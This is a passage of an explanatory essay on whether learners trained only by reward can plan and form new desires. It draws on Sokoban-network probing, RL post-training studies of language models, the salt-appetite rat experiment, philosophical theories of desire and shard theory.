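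They guessed that a Sokoban planner would represent two things about each square: whether and from which side the player will step onto it again, and whether and in which direction a box will be pushed off it. To check whether the network represents these things, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a network's activity for each possible answer and pick the answer with the highest sum. Each probe had five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The smaller probes used only the 32 numbers that the network stores for one square in one layer.

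The probes predicted the network's later moves far better than similar probes applied to the board itself, which means the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. However, a system acting from habit might also carry information about its next few moves, so Bush and colleagues examined how the probes' predictions changed while the network was processing a board.

The predicted moves formed paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the network began with a direct route for a box and replaced it with a longer one because the direct route was blocked. In others it changed which box would go to which target. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, the paths came to match its later moves more closely. This would explain why extra time helps.

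### Changing the plan

The strongest evidence comes from altering the network's activity. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the activity pattern that the probes associated with "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the pattern for the direction leading into the long route at the start of that route.

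The network then took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer the researchers altered. The same method sent a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Random patterns of similar strength worked about 30 per cent of the time for the player's route and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's, perhaps because any large disturbance can stop the network from taking the short route.

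The researchers supplied only the first direction of the long route, and the network found the rest itself. The probes also showed that its predicted path had changed to the long route. This suggests that the added pattern was not just a command to move in a certain direction. The corresponding experiment on a hiding animal would change what its brain represents about the predator, from leaving soon to never leaving, and test whether the animal flees. None of the experiments on mice and rats did anything close to this.

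Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network saved at different points in training. Only the copies that represented future moves well benefited reliably from extra time. Reward had evidently produced the representations and the benefit together, although the training included nothing about plans.

### How the network builds a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. They found 59 channels that store future moves. For example, high activity in a "right" channel at a square means that a box there will move right. When they erased what these channels had carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and to a random 37 of the 59, by 41.3 per cent.

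The network starts paths next to boxes and targets. Its connections then extend each path one square at a time, continuing straight ahead unless something is in the way. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a path and removes it, so a different path can replace it. If two paths for the same box survive, they suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. Some channels also store a move for later, so two boxes can cross the same square in different directions at different times.

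These connections encode how each move changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the effects of actions. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent's policy must encode this kind of information, but their theorem does not establish whether the agent uses it. This network does use it, because the same connections build the path it follows.

Training subtracted 0.1 from the network's reward for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of this penalty in the activity along a path. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because the shorter path connects a box to its target before the longer one is complete. They used this finding to make it take the longer route. A planner of this kind might do badly at waiting out a predator, because deciding whether to wait requires weighing what it loses with each step against the meal.

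*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied networks that sometimes pause for a few steps before they act. Their plans change especially fast during these pauses. The network loses some reward each time it pauses, but pausing can prevent a push that would make the level unsolvable.

### Learning how to learn

The rules of Sokoban never change, so training can build them into a network's connections. But an animal that meets a new kind of predator has to find out how it behaves. Researchers can also train networks to find out how a new task works, by giving them many related tasks instead of one.

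*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual method. A recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next, receives its own last action and the resulting reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the network's connections over many tasks. The researchers then fix the connections and give the network a new task. It can still learn, because its activity keeps a record of what has happened so far and its choices depend on that record. If training succeeds completely, the network behaves like the best possible learner for that range of tasks.

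Suppose each task introduces a new kind of predator. Half the kinds have a one-in-five chance of leaving at each step, and the other half never leave. The network first watches the predator from behind glass, then meets it beside food. If the network has seen this kind leave, hiding is worth 2.9, with the usual penalty of 1 per step. If it has watched the predator stay for ten steps, the chance that this kind ever leaves is only about 10 per cent, so the network should flee. After enough tasks, reward could teach the network to hide in the first case and flee in the second, and it would then respond correctly to a predator it had never met.

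Such a network would pass the most informative test for waiting animals, in which the animal learns elsewhere whether the predator leaves. But it would pass after thousands of tasks that rewarded it for hiding near food in exactly these circumstances. A first-occasion test therefore needs to use the first such occasion in the learner's whole training, not just the first with this predator.

Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network on a version of the two-step task that Daw and colleagues gave to people. After a win that followed an unusual transition, the network switched its first choice, as a learner with a model of the task would, even though it was trained with a model-free method. This behaviour doesn't require planning, although *Been There, Done That* (2018) calls the result remarkable. As in the original task, ordinary reinforcement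 can produce the same choices if the learner tracks which screen last brought a win, and the network's activity can store that information.

In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, works in a similar way. They suggested that slow learning from reward shapes its connections, and that its activity then does the fast learning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports some support for this from a task in which the rewarded choice kept changing. Learning from one session to the next depended on changes to connections in part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on that area's continuing activity. The same article describes later networks that learn a model of their surroundings and use imagined experience to change what they do. This resembles Dyna, except that the imagined experience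 changes the network's activity, not its connections. These networks are better candidates for planners because they predict an action's results before taking it.

### New levels and new kinds of task

A Sokoban network can solve a level it has never seen, using a sequence of pushes it has never been rewarded for. Its plan is new, and Bush and colleagues showed that the plan controls what it does. This refutes the claim that a learner trained only by reward can only repeat what was rewarded before. But reward had already reinforced planning itself on a huge number of similar levels. Planning in a new kind of task is harder, because the learner has to use its ability to plan where planning has never been rewarded.

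An animal that finds a predator beside food might get the food by waiting for the predator to leave. If the animal has often planned routes around obstacles, and the same mechanism can handle events such as a predator's departure, then planning to wait is a new problem of a familiar kind. If the mechanism handles only routes, the animal would need a new way of planning.

The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues studied still formed plans on boards with extra boxes, with no player, or with walls that appeared and disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues got a network trained on boards 10 squares wide to solve one 40 squares wide, but only after strengthening the connections that extend its paths. These are all variations on one game. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts, but they had trained that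 network on Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in any environment.

Researchers could test the predator case directly. They could train a network in some games to fetch food and in others to hide from predators that come and go, with the same controls and the same kind of board. They would then put food and a predator together for the first time. If the network hid, they could use a probe to check whether it already represented the predator's departure and its own later move to the food. If it did, changing the departure to "never" should make the network flee.

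### What does reward add to a language model?

Language models can attempt many kinds of task that they weren't individually trained on, so they seem like better candidates for planning in new situations. But they don't learn only from reward. They first learn to predict text, which includes many descriptions of people who hide, wait and come out when it is safe. If a language model suggests waiting for the predator to leave, the idea may come entirely from that text.

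Developers then often train the model further by reward. They give it problems with answers that a computer can check, let it write out its reasoning, and reward it only if the final answer is right. This makes models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether reward teaches models new abilities or makes them use old ones more often.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to settle this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 1 per cent chance on one attempt becomes 72 per cent over 128 attempts.

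Which model scores higher can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reward training, has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. After reward training, it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. The trained model does much better on a single attempt, averaging 45 per cent against 2 per cent. But over 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

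Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. Reward-trained models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate on single attempts from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

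A model can reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. On one test, they checked 25 very hard questions that the base model had answered correctly, and 24 had at least one sound solution. The base model also assigned a high probability to solutions written by the reward-trained model, though this check covered only two problems. The researchers concluded that reward had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning did better than its base model however many attempts each was given.

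### Teaching a model to combine functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached the opposite conclusion with a more controlled experiment. They invented meaningless names for 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated letters and another reverses the string, so applying both in turn changes "tihess" to "tihes" and then to "sehit". A model with 8 billion parameters first learned what each function does. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that combined two functions, and tested it on combinations of functions it had not practised combining.

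After this training, the model solved 64 per cent of new problems with two functions. Its success rose from 5 to about 30 per cent with three functions and from 1 to 15 per cent with four, although it had practised only with two. Rewarding it for single functions left its success near zero with three or more. When trained to imitate its own correct answers to the two-function problems, it solved only 15 per cent of problems with two functions and at most 2.6 per cent with three.

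Its mistakes also changed. Before the training, more than half of its answers to three-function problems ignored the combination altogether. Afterwards none did, and most of its mistakes came from getting a single function wrong.

However, the problem specified which functions to apply and in what order, much as the instructions to Skill Machines did. Countdown, another task in the same study, is closer to planning. The model has to find a way to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). Reward for combining string functions raised success on three-number problems from about 17 to 35 per cent, without any reward for Countdown. Success rose only if the model had already learned the basic skills of Countdown from examples.

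### Counting many attempts

Yuan and colleagues think that Yue and colleagues were misled by averaging over problems that the base model could already solve. Reward training puts little pressure on a model to learn something new if it can already do well. In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, the advantage of reward training also shrank with more attempts on easy problems, but on five-function problems it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

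The two results are compatible, since reward may sharpen old abilities on some problems and build new ones on others. But pass@k is a doubtful measure of what a model can already do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, given enough attempts. They reply that base models succeed within a realistic number of attempts, which is a reasonable but incomplete answer. A model that writes a correct solution once in a thousand attempts, and can't tell it from the other 999, is much like an animal that hides by luck. Training that makes the solution reliable adds something important, even if the model could already produce it occasionally.

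Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, point out that the model in the string experiment had already learned from a vast amount of text, presumably including code that applies one function to the result of another. Reward might therefore only have brought out an existing ability to combine functions. To rule this out, they trained a small network from scratch, so they knew everything it had seen.

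Their network learned to shorten strings by fixed rules. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They first trained it only on single steps, then rewarded it for reducing a string to a given letter within a limited answer length. The harder problems needed more steps than would fit, so the network had to find shortcuts, such as going from "bae" directly to "a".

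At the two hardest levels, the network solved none of 32 problems before reward training, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It first got better at single steps and only later began to use shortcuts, many of which it reused on other problems. A network that imitated its own successes improved faster at first but then stopped improving, and many of its shortcuts broke the rules.

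This difference comes from the reward method, which compares several attempts at the same problem and scores each by its reward minus the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores 0.75 and each failure −0.25. A shortcut that appears in three successes and three failures totals 3 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 1.5 and becomes more likely. A shortcut that appears in one success and nine failures totals −1.5 and becomes less likely. Imitation would strengthen both, since both appear in successful attempts.

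Reward training reliably produced these shortcuts only if the first training had included runs of several shortening steps in a row. A network that had seen about as many shortening steps, but scattered among others, did much worse. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model with 4 billion parameters that simplified logical circuits. Before reward training, it rarely solved the test problems even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts at four levels of difficulty, each with 40 problems. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, replacing "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which is valid because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false.

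### Does the model have to succeed by luck first?

If a model never succeeds, every attempt gets the same reward and there is nothing to learn from. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested how much this matters with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit. Applied in that order, they turn 52718 into 27185 and then 57185. Three small language models learned to do each operation almost perfectly, but they solved none of 150 new problems that required sequences of both, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

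Qu then rewarded the models for correct sequences. Two didn't improve, and the third, Gemma, improved a great deal. Before the reward training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. All three models improved when Qu gave them 100 worked examples of sequences before the reward training.

| Model | Worked examples of sequences | Solved on one attempt before reward training | After |
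|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% |

Knowing how to do each part was therefore not enough. These models resemble the animal that can hide and can forage but has no mechanism for joining the two, so reward can help only after the animal has waited by chance. Qu also found that some models that had never practised adding 3 by itself learned to do it correctly in longer problems, but still failed when asked to do it alone.

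*Select and Improve* (2026) found the same need for a starting point in a different kind of mathematics. Reward extended a model's ability to solve chains of problems only if its earlier training had included some two-part chains. *Select and Improve* describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. The disagreement may depend on whether Yuan and colleagues' model occasionally combined functions correctly before the reward training. Their model solved 5 per cent of three-function problems early on, far more than Gemma needed.

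A designer can make learning depend less on a first success by rewarding partial progress. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model produced the desired behaviour about 0.5 per cent of the time. Rewarding complete success did not teach it this behaviour, but more detailed rewards raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent. An animal waiting for a predator to leave gets no reward for partial progress unless an earlier event, such as the predator turning to go, has become rewarding through secondary reinforcement.

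What a model practises also affects whether it can combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often got more than 69 per cent right on each skill but rarely solved problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on separate skills might not be enough for a model to combine them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model trained on mathematics problems joined in pairs reached 69 per cent accuracy on problems joined in threes, compared with 40 per cent after training on single problems.

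Practice at combining skills carries over to new structures, though unevenly. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models by reward on Countdown. The models could then solve problems with more numbers than they had met in training, and with new arrangements of operations. They learned arrangements that divide the work evenly before those that need a long chain of dependent steps, and continued to struggle when most of the work fell on the right-hand side of the expression.

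### Solutions that nobody had written

Language models have since solved much harder problems than these exercises. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved this unit distance conjecture and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*).

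Nobody had found a disproof in 80 years, so the model can't have copied it from its training text. This shows that a model trained on text and reward can produce a new solution to a hard problem, but not how much of that ability came from reward. The text contained an enormous number of proofs and techniques, and reward may have taught the model to combine them, to check its work, or to keep trying for longer. To separate these contributions, researchers would have to give the same problem to the model from before reward training, with as much computing time, and to versions trained with different kinds of reward. They can make such comparisons in the small experiments with strings and circuits, so those experiments are still useful even though their problems are much easier.

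### A language model on a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in much the same way as the Sokoban network was examined. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. On the smallest grids, 97 per cent of its moves were the best available, and on the largest, 79 per cent were. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference.

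In grids where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with a useless key on it about two-thirds of the time.

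A planner that fetched the key only to open the door should ignore it once the door is gone. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An animal can similarly come to want to pass a landmark because it used to lead to food, though the model may have learned its association from text. A general attraction to keys would also have helped the model with the locked door, so its success there is weaker evidence of a plan than it first appears.

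The researchers also trained probes on the model's activity and recovered a rough map of the grid. The map got about 70 per cent of the squares right and usually placed the player and the goal close to their real positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so some mistakes may come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Overall, though, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, so the probes captured only part of the information it used.

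Other probes predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time just before it wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent just after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, they predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Longer sequences were easier to predict before the reasoning than after it, perhaps because the model's activity after reasoning was mostly about the next move.

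When researchers changed the Sokoban network's predicted path, the network followed the new one. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar, replacing parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the player or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the part of the text that described the grid or just before the move. They saw no effect when they altered a single layer at the places where the probes had found the map and the upcoming moves, so the model may not use what the probes found there to choose its moves.

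## Can something be wanted before it has been rewarding?

A plan to wait out a predator may depend on a desire the animal has never had. It has long wanted food and safety, but now it may also want the predator to leave, or want this food without the danger beside it. A predator's departure has never brought it food, and it is already safe in its refuge. If animals can want only what has rewarded them before, it is hard to see why this one would want the predator to leave. Whether it can want this depends partly on what a desire is.

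### Desire as readiness to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (Pineda-Oliva, 2021) argues for a version that also applies to animals, because perceptions and memories can guide the actions as well as beliefs. The definition doesn't mention reward, so an animal could want a predator to leave even if no predator's departure had ever benefited it.

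Hiding doesn't show that the animal wants the predator to leave, because hiding doesn't make it leave. Pineda-Oliva discusses a similar case, in which someone wants the temperature to drop but can't lower it. The person still has the desire if they would try to lower the temperature once they believed they could. An experimenter could therefore give the animal a way to make the predator leave. Suppose it has learned elsewhere, with no food around, that shaking a certain branch scares this kind of predator off. If hiding carries no penalty, waiting is worth 6.4, but an immediate departure would make the food worth 10. The animal should shake the branch if the penalty for the effort is less than 3.6. If there is no food, it gains nothing from the departure and shouldn't shake the branch.

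Critics object that the theory implies desires where there are none. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from it and sees no point in it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but he doesn't seem to want them on. Similarly, a frightened animal might freeze, and the predator might lose interest because its prey isn't moving. Freezing tends to make the predator leave, but the animal would freeze even if it had learned that this attracted predators. Pineda-Oliva's version doesn't count this as a desire for the predator to leave, because it requires the animal's behaviour to depend on its information about what makes predators leave.

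Pineda-Oliva also points out that a desire normally ends when you believe you have got what you wanted. This helps to tell apart the two desires the animal might have. A desire for the predator to leave should end when the predator leaves, while a desire to eat the food safely should last until the animal has eaten.

### Desire as reward

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder define desire in terms of learning rather than action, developing Dretske's idea that desires determine what reinforces behaviour. On their view, as Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, desiring something for its own sake consists in the brain's reward system treating it as a reward, meaning that getting it triggers learning that strengthens whatever led to it. The desire is a lasting feature of how the system is organised, so an animal still has it when asleep.

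On this theory, an animal can want something that has never rewarded it, because its reward system may be ready to respond to something that hasn't happened yet. Pober's example is Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. The theory seems to imply that she had wanted frog legs all along, or at least something they provide, such as the taste of chicken. Similarly, an animal that had never seen a predator leave might already want a predator to leave, if that would strengthen whatever the animal had just been doing. But this readiness to learn when a predator leaves wouldn't explain why the animal hid before any predator had left.

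Arpaly and Schroeder have a better explanation of the hiding. Their definition covers only what an animal wants for its own sake. They think wanting something as a means is just having such a desire together with a belief. The animal could want the predator to leave, without any change to its reward system, because it wants food and believes the predator's departure would make the food safe to take.

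Pober objects that Arpaly and Schroeder have chosen the wrong part of the reward system. The system compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected. A desire has to move an animal before it gets what it wants, but the system registers received reward only afterwards. Pober therefore proposes that a desire is the reward system's prediction that something will be rewarding. In his example, Homer's mouth waters at a chocolate bar he loved as a child, but when he eats it, he finds it far too sweet. Pober's theory implies that Homer wanted the bar and it disappointed him, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder's implies that he didn't really want it, because it turned out not to be a reward.

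Pober supports this with a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, in which monkeys got juice for pressing the correct lever after a light came on. Early in training, their dopamine neurons responded to the juice. Later, the neurons responded instead to the light, which was the first sign that juice was coming.

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desires with predictions but rejected the idea because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content but call for different responses. If it rains when you expected sun, you should change your belief, but if you wanted sun, you would change the weather if you could. A simpler reply is that Homer's reward system predicted that the bar would be rewarding, not that he would get it. The prediction was false, but he did get the bar he wanted.

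Pober's theory gives a less certain answer about the waiting animal. The animal's reward system may predict some reward when a predator turns to leave, because safety has followed before, but food never has. If the system relies only on what followed past departures, it would give the animal no reason to want this departure for the sake of food. The animal could want the departure for that reason only if its reward system can predict a reward that it has never received after a predator left.

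### Rats that changed their minds about salt

An experiment with rats shows that something like this can happen. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with three metal levers. One lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats didn't have to press the levers, and they couldn't avoid the salt. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

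After at least 50 pairings of lever and solution, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that produce a strong appetite for salt, as if the body had run short of it. The rats had never been in this state. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the third lever.

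The rats did all this before they had tasted the salt in their new state. More than 80 per cent also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues while the lever was there, as rats do when something tastes good. When Robinson and Berridge gave them the solution later that day, they reacted this way to it 40 times as often as they had before. Five days later, with their salt levels back to normal, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they hadn't tasted the solution again.

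Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever could be attractive. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the third lever didn't become attractive. In other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that builds up in active neurons. It rose sharply in several areas involved in reward when the rats both lacked salt and saw the salt lever. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) reports that the lack of salt alone produced no significant rise in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons.

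### Why stored values predict the opposite

Suppose the salt solution is worth −10 to a rat normally and 10 when the rat lacks salt. After 50 pairings, a model-free learner with a step size of 0.1 values the lever at about −9.95. The injections don't change this value, so the rat should still avoid the lever. Presenting the lever without the solution brings the value closer to 0 but never above it. The rat would have to taste the solution seven times while lacking salt before the value became positive.

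A successor representation would also fail, because it relies on the learned value of salt, which is still −10. Even full look-ahead isn't enough. Dayan and Berridge point out that a rat with a perfect model could predict the salty taste but could judge its value only from bad experiences. The rat needs some other way to value salt according to its body's current state.

Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that adds the logarithm of κ (kappa), a number representing the body's state, to the value the rat has learned. When κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the value stays the same. If the lack of salt raises the logarithm to 15, a learned value of −10 becomes 5. This describes the reversal, but κ has to apply only to salt, or the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. So the rat must have learned that the lever leads to salt,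 not just that it leads to something bad.

*Reward Bases* describes a learner that keeps this information without looking ahead. It stores a separate value for each kind of reward and weights each value by what the body needs. If a lever predicts one unit of salt and the weight for salt changes from −10 to 10, the lever's value immediately changes from −10 to 10. This resembles successor features. *Reward Bases* applies the idea to rewards that lose value, and correctly predicts that the dopamine response to a lever should fall on the first trial after its reward loses value. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, also found that rats that had eaten their fill released less dopamine at a signal for food, without any new pairing of the signal with food. This makes Pober's theory more plausible, since predicted reward can evidently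 change before the animal gets the reward again.

The salt rats had nevertheless never learned that salt could be good. Natural selection is the most likely source of that information, because wild animals often run short of salt and can die from the lack of it. Robinson and Berridge mention reports that elephants in Kenya follow volcanic smoke back to a mountain where they have found salt before.

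Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally made rats' dopamine neurons less active, but made them very active when the rats were short of salt. Its authors knew of no other food that can either punish or reward an animal depending on the state of its body. Smaller changes are common, however. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that warmth is more pleasant when you are cold, and food is more pleasant when you are hungry.

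### Why did the thirsty rats have to taste first?

The salt rats' behavior seems to contradict Dickinson and Dawson's finding that rats worked harder for sugar water when thirsty only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Both groups were in a new state and knew what a lever led to, but only the salt rats acted as if they knew what that outcome was now worth.

Robinson and Berridge think the difference lies in what the rats had learned. The salt lever was a signal, and the body's state can directly change how attractive a signal is. The thirsty rats had learned to perform an action for a result, so they had to rely on their memory of how good that result had been. Robinson and Berridge also cite a 1968 experiment that does not fit this division neatly. Rats that lacked salt immediately began pressing more often on a lever that had delivered salt, although they could have treated the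 lever as a signal too.

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* suggests that the deciding factor is how soon the result follows. It proposes that inherited circuits can respond to the body's needs only when the brain predicts something very specific, such as a salty taste that is about to arrive. The salt reached the rat's mouth as soon as the lever went back into the wall, but the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a container and open a flap before they could drink.

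Bernard Balleine found evidence for this in 1992. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry still pressed it often when full, but they didn't go through the flap to get the food. Rats trained when full did the reverse when hungry, pressing slowly but often going through the flap. Pressing the lever and opening the flap are both actions, so the difference between signals and actions doesn't easily explain these findings. The flap might have smelled of food, but a later experiment also found that experience in the new state mattered more for distant results than for nearly immediate ones.

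A further test would repeat the salt experiment with a delay of several seconds between the lever and the salt. If the effect depends on timing, the lever should become much less attractive to rats that lack salt. The researchers would first need to check that the rats still avoided the lever before the injections, since animals also learn less well with a delay.

The waiting animal has a different problem from the salt rats. It knows what hunger is like and what food is worth, but it has to connect the food with the predator's departure, which may be several steps away. An inherited circuit that responds only to immediate results wouldn't make this connection, and might even do harm by making the food so attractive that the animal comes out too early. The salt rats' attraction was similarly unhelpful when they gnawed a metal lever that wasn't salty.

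### Many small influences

Shard theory is another account of how old rewards might lead to new wants. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the proposal, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed to explain how people come to value things. When an event is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it. If you tell a joke and enjoy seeing a friend smile, you become more likely to think of telling jokes or seeing that friend. Over time, this produces many separate influences on your decisions, called shards, each active in certain circumstances.

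*Shard Theory*, a longer overview, describes how these influences might grow. A baby gets a lollipop into its mouth, and the sugar strengthens whatever made it reach for a bright red disc. If crying then brings a lollipop within reach, the reward strengthens both crying and reaching. The overview assumes that the baby also learns to predict what it will see, because rewards are too rare for it to learn about the world from them alone. Once the baby has a model of its surroundings, the same influences can respond to a lollipop that the baby only expects to find. They "bid" for plans, meaning that each makes the baby more or less likely to choose a plan depending on what the model predicts.

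Both past meals and past encounters with predators would then influence the waiting animal. When it imagines going straight for the food, the influence of past meals draws it towards the plan, but the influence of past predators pushes it away more strongly. When it imagines hiding until the predator leaves and then eating, it is still drawn to the food and feels little aversion. The animal could choose to wait without first acquiring a separate desire for the predator to leave. But this works only if its model puts the two steps together, and if the influence of past meals also applies to food it merely expects to eat.

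### How does an old influence reach a new situation?

People who use shard theory disagree about how these influences come to affect decisions in unfamiliar situations. Suppose an animal has learned to fear predators it can see, and is now thinking of sheltering in a cave. Some think this fear affects the decision only if the thought of the cave brings predators to mind. If it does, the animal feels some of its usual fear, and learning strengthens the connection between caves and predators. If nothing about the cave suggests predators, the animal will go in, and only a bad experience will teach it to be wary of caves. On this view, planning is the same influences responding to one imagined step after another, rather than a separate ability.

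Others think that a more sophisticated animal can work out what its fear is for. A planner in its brain infers that the fear helps it avoid predators, and makes avoiding predators a goal. The animal can then check any plan for the risk of meeting predators, including a plan to use a cave that doesn't frighten it.

The planner might help explain how people prepare for wants they don't have yet. Someone who has just had a large meal can still shop for tomorrow's dinner. But defenders of the simpler view can reply that finding a predator in a plan has to matter to the animal, or it would notice the danger and carry on. They think the old fear makes it matter.

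A planner would also have to decide what goal an influence implies, and past behaviour may not settle this. Hiding from predators could imply that the animal should avoid capture, stay out of sight, or keep as far from predators as possible. These goals may have required the same actions in the past, but when a predator stands beside food, an animal that aims to avoid capture can wait nearby, while one that aims to keep as far away as possible can't. The overview describes a similar problem when several influences converge on a common rule, because a rule that satisfies them all in familiar circumstances doesn't determine what to do in others.

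The existing evidence doesn't show which of these views is right, but some of it fits the simpler one better. Balleine's rats kept pressing for food when they were full, and then didn't collect it. A planner that knew the pressing was for food should have stopped. The language model that Arghal and colleagues studied often went after keys that no longer opened anything. Without a working amygdala, Choi and Kim's rats didn't stay away from the robot, though they might have if they had adopted avoiding it as a separate goal. But these rats had little time to form such a goal, and a planner may also need the amygdala.

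The salt experiment shows that an influence from past experience can reverse without gradual retraining. But it doesn't support the planning account, because nothing in the rats' past behaviour implied that salt was good. To explain the result, both accounts would have to include an inherited response to the body's needs.

Artificial networks would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train a network to avoid predators in many games, and find and disable the part that makes it retreat from a predator it can see. They would then give it a new game in which some routes lead past predators that are out of sight. A network that had made avoiding predators a separate goal should still choose a safe route, but one that relied on the disabled part should not. The researchers would need to check that the network could still recognise predators and predict where they were. The overview says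 that shard theory will probably not succeed, and that it has no good explanation of how people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older.

### Wanting as a means and wanting for its own sake

The waiting animal's desire for the predator to leave could derive entirely from its desire for food. The desire would then begin when the animal realised that it could eat once the predator left, and end if that stopped being true. Suppose a bird carries off the food while the predator is still there. An animal that had been shaking the branch only to get the food should stop. If it kept shaking it even though its refuge was safe, it would seem to want the predator gone for some other reason, such as relief from fear.

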